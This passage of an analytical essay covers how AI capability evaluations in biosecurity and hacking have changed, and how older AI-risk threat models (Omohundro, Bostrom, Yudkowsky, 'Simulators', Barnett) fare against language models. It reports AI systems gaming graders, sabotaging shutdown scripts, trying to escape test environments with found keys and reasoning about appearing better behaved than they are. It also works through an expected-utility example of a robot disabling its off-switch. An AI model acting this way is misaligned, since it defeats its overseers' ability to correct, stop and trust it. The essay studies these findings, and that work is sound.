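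*ABC-Bench* (2026) gave eight models software tools and set them practical molecular biology tasks. The agents matched or outperformed human experts in a comparison based on 175 hours of the experts' work. In three laboratory checks described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a robot successfully assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven agents could at least begin to operate specialised biological software, which might otherwise require an expert.

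GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can now carry out some design work on their own, and that experts can use them to try out far more designs than before. A test that compares a chatbot's answers with a web search doesn't measure either of these abilities. Every randomised laboratory study so far has tested beginners, not experts. A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial writes in a METR article (2026) that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

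Automated laboratories could also move the skill from the user to whoever built the laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a Chinese laboratory where agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. The research shows that a lack of manual skill may not always limit what a person can do, though Turner points out that it doesn't show that a beginner could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

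The older tests also omitted routine laboratory judgment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Earlier tests mostly used the tidy charts that scientists choose for publication.

### From hacking puzzles to real networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology because a tester can build a network and let a model attack it. But the early hacking tests were small too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes them as isolated tasks, such as solving a staged challenge or finding a flaw that programmers had already fixed but that was not in the model's training data.

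The designer of such a puzzle has planted a flaw for the solver to find. An attacker on a real network doesn't know whether a flaw exists, has to combine several steps, and may have to avoid being noticed. A good score on puzzles could therefore overstate what a model can do in practice. But the puzzles didn't test planning and persistence, the abilities that improved most with agents, so a score could also understate what a model can do.

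By the end of 2025, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated". His company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin had given the agents extra training and human expertise, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from the same models. They are better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, since one could add similar training and expertise. Slater also has a commercial interest, because Armadin sells AI attacks that companies use to test their defences.

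In June 2026 the testing company Irregular released a benchmark of larger pieces of an attack, such as gaining extra privileges on a computer or reaching a restricted part of a network. Slater wants tests to go further and measure long attacks in copies of real systems, including what they cost. Measuring cost is useful because, even if every leading model can eventually break into a test network, one might need $50 to do it and another $50,000.

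Having models look for unknown flaws in real software is more realistic still, but harder to score. A tester can confirm each flaw a model finds but can't count the ones it missed, so can't report what percentage it found. AISI's engineers tried something similar in July 2026, when they used leading models to search their own research platform for configuration errors.

Around the same time, UK AISI reported that raising the usual cap on agents' computation changed how capable they appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the technology seemed to be improving. Such a cap matters much less for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

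More realistic tests are also harder to contain. Slater told Axios that models were trying to break out of their test environments, in one case with access keys they had found. Nearly all tests also rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not it recognises the test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

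### What developers now compare their models with

While models did worse than biologists on knowledge tests, a developer could use a low score to argue that a model was safe to release. In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* presented the test as the first major study of its kind. Developers could no longer use such tests to rule out the danger, though the tests couldn't confirm it either, as the Active Site trial later showed.

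Without waiting for a trial, OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025). Under the April 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

The fixed date solves a problem with the original definition of uplift. By 2025, an ordinary web search often included an AI-written answer. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers, along with every known AI website, to create a group that had "only the internet". The comparison still works in an experiment, but an internet without AI is no longer what somebody without a chatbot would use.

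Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned a virus-recovery procedure with help from either Beam, made by the company Reflection, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This comparison shows how much danger one release adds to what is already available, which Reflection needs to know when deciding whether to release Beam. But if each new model raised beginners' success rate by a tenth over the last one, no single release would look alarming, and after ten releases the rate would be 2.6 times as high.

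The Beam trial involved no laboratory work, and the report says its result isn't statistically significant. In both respects, it resembles the 2024 studies. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Which way the tests were wrong

The early studies by RAND and OpenAI may well have been right about the models they tested. In 2025, stronger models with fewer restrictions still made no clear difference to whether beginners finished their laboratory work. The early studies understated the danger mainly when readers applied their results to agents or expert users, which the studies had not covered.

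Knowledge tests, by contrast, led people to overestimate AI. Forecasters who saw models outscore virologists on these tests expected the models to help beginners far more than they did. Outdated tests almost certainly don't fully explain the forecasters' errors, because they also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. Still, the median forecast was that AI would more than double beginners' success rate.

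A written test can overstate the danger of a chatbot because it rewards fluency and recall, which are only part of what a person needs in a laboratory. It can also understate the danger of an agent because it doesn't measure the agent's ability to do the work itself. Because the direction of the error depends on who is using the model and how, this is a weaker case of framework lag than BLEU. Nobody has an independent measure of the true danger.

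Knowledge tests are largely no longer useful for decisions about the leading models, since nearly all of those models now pass. Laboratory trials are more informative but slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and six months passed between its last session and publication. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

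Repeating the trial would also settle a disagreement. Even after seeing the first results, forecasters expected only 7% of beginners with 2026 models to complete the core tasks. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much bad advice held people back, the actual figure should be considerably higher.

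## Threat models written before language models

The misuse tests assume a person who wants to do harm, whereas an older group of threat models concerns what an AI system itself would do in pursuit of a goal that its designers had got slightly wrong. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did the most to shape these models. When they wrote their main texts, no program could hold an ordinary conversation. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out, many readers concluded that the texts described a technology nobody had built.

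### A chess robot that resists being turned off

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His main example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

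The argument assumes a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

U measures how desirable each outcome is, and P is the probability of that outcome if the system takes that action. Suppose the robot scores 1 for every game it wins and expects to win 1,000 more. If there is a 20% chance that its owners will turn it off tonight, its expected score falls to 800. Disabling the switch would take the time of five games and leave an expected score of 995, so the robot disables it. If its designers subtract 300 points for tampering with the switch, disabling it is worth only 695, and the robot leaves it alone. The robot would also leave the switch alone if U counted only the current game, or if it had no information that the switch existed.

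Real chess programs are like that last robot. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the program's search space. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can foresee the effects of their actions in the world. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro was still puzzled that clever people resisted a point his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends. The logic is simple, and the dispute is about which systems meet its conditions.

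Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to remove circular preferences and all similar weaknesses. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will travel in circles and waste its money. He predicted that these systems would end up with an explicit utility function and protect it from change.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) relied on weaker assumptions, noting that an agent can tolerate some inconsistency if nobody is around to exploit it. Bostrom's first thesis was that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His second was that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck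 its count. Bostrom added that an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

He also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine with a simple, pointless goal than one with human-like values. He considered that a machine might inherit human motives, but his example was a detailed copy of a human brain. He didn't list training on human writing, which passes on human concepts without copying anybody's brain.

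### Why values looked hard to specify

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies come true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he tells it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction prevents only one disaster, because the user cares about her health, her state of mind, the neighbours and much else that he didn't mention.

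A year later Yudkowsky applied the idea to machine learning. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and then making them value human happiness. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

His reason was that examples never determine a concept. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. Each could count as a smile or not, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible definitions of a smile. Every labelled example rules out half of the remaining definitions, but a billion examples would still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000,000) of them. The definition the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and it may generalise differently from us in cases that never came up in training.

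Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would certainly not confuse a molecular smiley with a human smile. He had already complained in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky was mistaking reinforcement learning for one particular kind of neural network, when it is a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means.

The older claims therefore differ in how much they assume about the design.

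| Claim | What it requires | Does it fit a system that only predicts text? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit utility function | A designer who writes one, or a system that redesigns itself | No |
| Simple goals are easier to build in than human-like values | A designer who has to state the goal | No, since the system learns human concepts from text |
| An agent has reasons to stay on and gather resources | Goals about the future, and the ability to foresee effects | Only for characters in the text it writes |
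| A system exploits gaps between its stated objective and the intended one | Strong selection for a high score | Barely, since its actions earn no score |
| Good behaviour in familiar cases may not carry over to new ones | Learning from examples | Yes |

### Neither agent, oracle nor tool

Writers in this tradition usually sorted advanced AI by how people would use it. *Janus' Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the standard types. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. Other writers added the tool, a system built for a particular job.

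In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, a writer known as janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents, oracles or tools. Developers trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text, so it could write a convincing villain and, just as readily, the hero who defeats him. It is therefore a poor example of an agent. It isn't an oracle either, because the best continuation of a text by a confused author is often wrong. It also isn't a tool, because nobody designed it for a particular job.

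Janus proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. A simulator can produce characters with goals without sharing those goals, just as the laws of physics govern engineers but have no goals themselves. The older texts had tacitly assumed that the system developers train is also the agent that acts, but in GPT-3 the two were different. Janus didn't conclude that language models were safe, because a good enough predictor could simulate a dangerous agent as well as a harmless one. Janus also complained that researchers were underestimating GPT-3 by testing it like an oracle, with lists of questions and answers.

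The argument depends most on how GPT-3 was trained. During training, the model never acted on its own predictions, and nobody scored what happened as a result. Training therefore gave it no incentive to make the world more predictable or to avoid being switched off. This is a good reason to doubt that a pure predictor would have Omohundro's drives, but it applies only to models trained this way. OpenAI was already training GPT-3's successors further on people's ratings of their answers.

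### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

A year later, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had also undermined a second part of the old picture. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is easy to mistake for a cruder claim, that MIRI expected AI never to understand human values. Barnett says explicitly that MIRI didn't. He separates three problems:

- getting an AI to understand what people value
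- getting a usable function that tells us how good or bad an outcome is
- getting an AI to care about that function

Barnett thinks MIRI expected the second problem to be hard as well as the third. An AI could understand our values and still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't supply the function. GPT-4, however, would say whether an outcome was good or bad, and its judgments were close to an average person's. It also usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concludes that the second problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

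In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that GPT-4's ethical behaviour might in principle be fake, but he finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of language models do. He adds that this doesn't prove that smarter systems will be easy to align.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting people's judgments. He had expected it to be hard to make the machines adopt those judgments as their own preferences. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejecting the opposite reading and pointing out that the story's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. The story is about how much information a safe goal has to contain.

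Others in the discussion under Barnett's essay asked what GPT-4's moral judgment was good for. One commenter argued that a programmer could always have told a machine to telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thought this solved the problem. A critic answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can apply its judgment at every step of its own reasoning. The critic has the stronger argument about usefulness, but the telephone example shows that access to good advice doesn't make a system follow it.

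MIRI's defenders also gave a reason why caring should be harder than understanding. Training will correct a system's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to mistakes, but a system with the wrong values can still get its chemistry right. Developers can penalise bad conduct too, but the defenders argued that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well because it had worked out that this served its goal, and it would then earn the same rewards as a system that cared. If so, developers can't tell the two apart by their good behaviour in training, which is an equally serious problem for Barnett's stronger claim and for any confident claim that GPT-4 didn't care.

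### Which reading the early texts support

The most quoted line from 2007 is "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Yudkowsky reads it as a claim about what a goal has to include. That is the natural reading, and the Outcome Pump understands nothing in any case.

*Magical Categories* is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later account. It says that a novice thinks the task is to force an AI to do what we want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". The difficulty is in communicating the boundary of a category such as "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. In December 2008, his *What I Think, If Not Why* added that English sentences like "make people happy" "cannot describe the values of a Friendly AI". These passages present specifying values as a central difficulty, as Barnett says. Nate Soares of MIRI did the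 same in a 2017 talk about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett quotes his comment that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

Yudkowsky can reply that in Hibbard's design the category a machine learns is also the goal it pursues, so communicating the category and instilling the goal are one task. That is a fair reading of *Magical Categories*, but it means the essay didn't separate two problems that he now says were always distinct. MIRI's 2017 research agenda did separate them. It says a system clever enough to work out its designers' intentions must also be built to pursue them, and compares one that isn't to people who understand why evolution made sex pleasant and use contraception anyway. The agenda also recommends that machines learn values from data, so the claim that MIRI wanted to write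 out human values by hand is wrong.

The texts therefore support Barnett on the history and Yudkowsky on what matters most. MIRI presented specification as a major problem in its own right, and it turned out to be easier than expected, at least for ordinary cases. But MIRI had also said, years before GPT-4, that understanding wouldn't be enough. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded in the same discussion that "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", which means getting a system to adopt the goal its trainers intend.

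One forecast did fail. A colleague of Yudkowsky's acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general. The order matters because if AI understands people while it is still weak, researchers have time to use that understanding.

GPT-4 also didn't test the cases that worried Yudkowsky most. *Complexity of value*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that a philosopher's list of good things wouldn't fit into one page of code. Language models made that nearly irrelevant, since nobody has to write the code. But the article also argues that values have no simple core, so a system trained to act well on three kinds of problem may act badly on a fourth. Agreement with an average person on familiar questions is weak evidence of how a system will act on a new kind of problem.

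### Training on results

Reasoning models and agents changed the training that "Simulators" had relied on. A text predictor learns by minimising

−log P(next token | text so far)

averaged over text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning instead has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. It maximises

expected reward = Σ P(attempt) × R(attempt)

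where the attempts are the model's own and R is the score. This has the same form as the formula for the chess robot. The difference is that here the training process does the maximising, and the model that comes out of it need not represent the reward or aim at it.

Cheating can spread without anybody intending it. Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts at hard programming tasks. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and tampered ones pass 90%. Of 1,000 attempts, 198 honest ones and 9 tampered ones pass, so tampering makes up 4% of the successes. If developers train the model to imitate its successes and repeat the process, the share rises to 48% after three rounds and 81% after four. If the tests catch all tampering, the share falls to zero.

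Omohundro described this weakness in 2008. In his example, a chess robot keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can stop playing and change the number. Omohundro thought the solution was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. Trainers can rarely do that, because they need a score that a program can calculate.

### Three experiments from 2025

METR, which measured the time horizons, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks. In one task that asked for faster code, o3's program looked up the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this, and it answered no each time.

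This looks like a small case of a system that can identify what people want but does something else, although o3's ability to recognise the cheating when asked doesn't prove that it took the user's wishes into account at the time. An instruction to get the best possible score is also ambiguous. METR suggested that the research tasks made cheating more likely because the model could see the scoring code. In a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%).

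Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested the older prediction about off-switches. They gave models a series of simple mathematics problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was confused about which instruction to prioritise. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, o3 stopped resisting. This is a strong objection to treating the 79 runs as self-preservation, but it doesn't explain every result. Palisade later reported that some models, in some conditions, sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, and that models sometimes did so despite instructions not to interfere. A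 model could behave this way without wishing to survive. On Bostrom's account, it would resist because staying on is useful for finishing the task. But a habit of removing obstacles, learned in training, would produce the same behaviour without that reasoning.

The third experiment examined what models learn from cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better behaved than it was.

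The researchers made this outcome more likely by supplying the documents and choosing tasks with known flaws, so the percentages don't describe any model that Anthropic sells. Changing one instruction produced a more informative result. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost constantly, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

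"Simulators" explains that better than a theory in which the model simply becomes a score maximiser, since the score and the cheating were the same in both versions. In human writing, people who cheat against instructions tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, unlike people who cheat with permission. The model seems to have learned what sort of character it was, which affected everything else it did. So reinforcement learning brought back behaviour that the older texts had described, but how it spread depended on what the model had learned from human writing.

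Developers have since replaced the models used in all three experiments, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The experiments still show that the behaviour can occur in language models.

### A framework that became relevant again

The criticism of the older threat models was largely right for pure text predictors. Someone who applied them directly to GPT-3 would have looked for a fixed goal that wasn't there, but discarding them for that reason would have been poor preparation for o3. The technology had moved away from the older texts' assumptions and then part of the way back, because developers restored a condition the threat models depended on when they trained systems on the results of their actions. BLEU had a similar recovery when developers stopped tuning their translation systems on it, though that recovery came from a change in how people used the score.

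Some of these claims have regained more support than others. There is now good evidence that systems will exploit flawed objectives. The evidence that they will protect themselves is much weaker, because it depends so heavily on the instructions they are given. The idea of an explicit utility function has not come back at all. In 2023, it would have been better to record which claims needed a system trained on results, and to set those aside until such systems existed, than to accept or reject the whole framework.

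No measurement yet shows whether a capable model cares about human values or only acts as though it does, but some observations would support one side or the other. Vojta Kovarik, who defended MIRI's position in the comments under Barnett's essay, said he would change his mind if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from talking models out of their rules. Barnett's position would also gain support if cheating kept falling as models became more capable and their tasks longer, including on tasks where nobody had trained against it. Evidence for Yudkowsky's side would be models that went on resisting shutdown or acquiring access they didn't need after being clearly told not to, and that did so more often as they became more capable.

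A developer could run a sharper test by saving copies of one model at several stages of reinforcement learning and giving each copy the same new opportunities to cheat or avoid shutdown. If results-based training creates general goals, misbehaviour should increase from stage to stage, regardless of how the instructions describe the situation. If "Simulators" is closer to the truth, misbehaviour should depend mainly on the character that the instructions and training suggest. Either result would be hard to trust if the copies could detect the test, and later copies would probably be better at detecting it.
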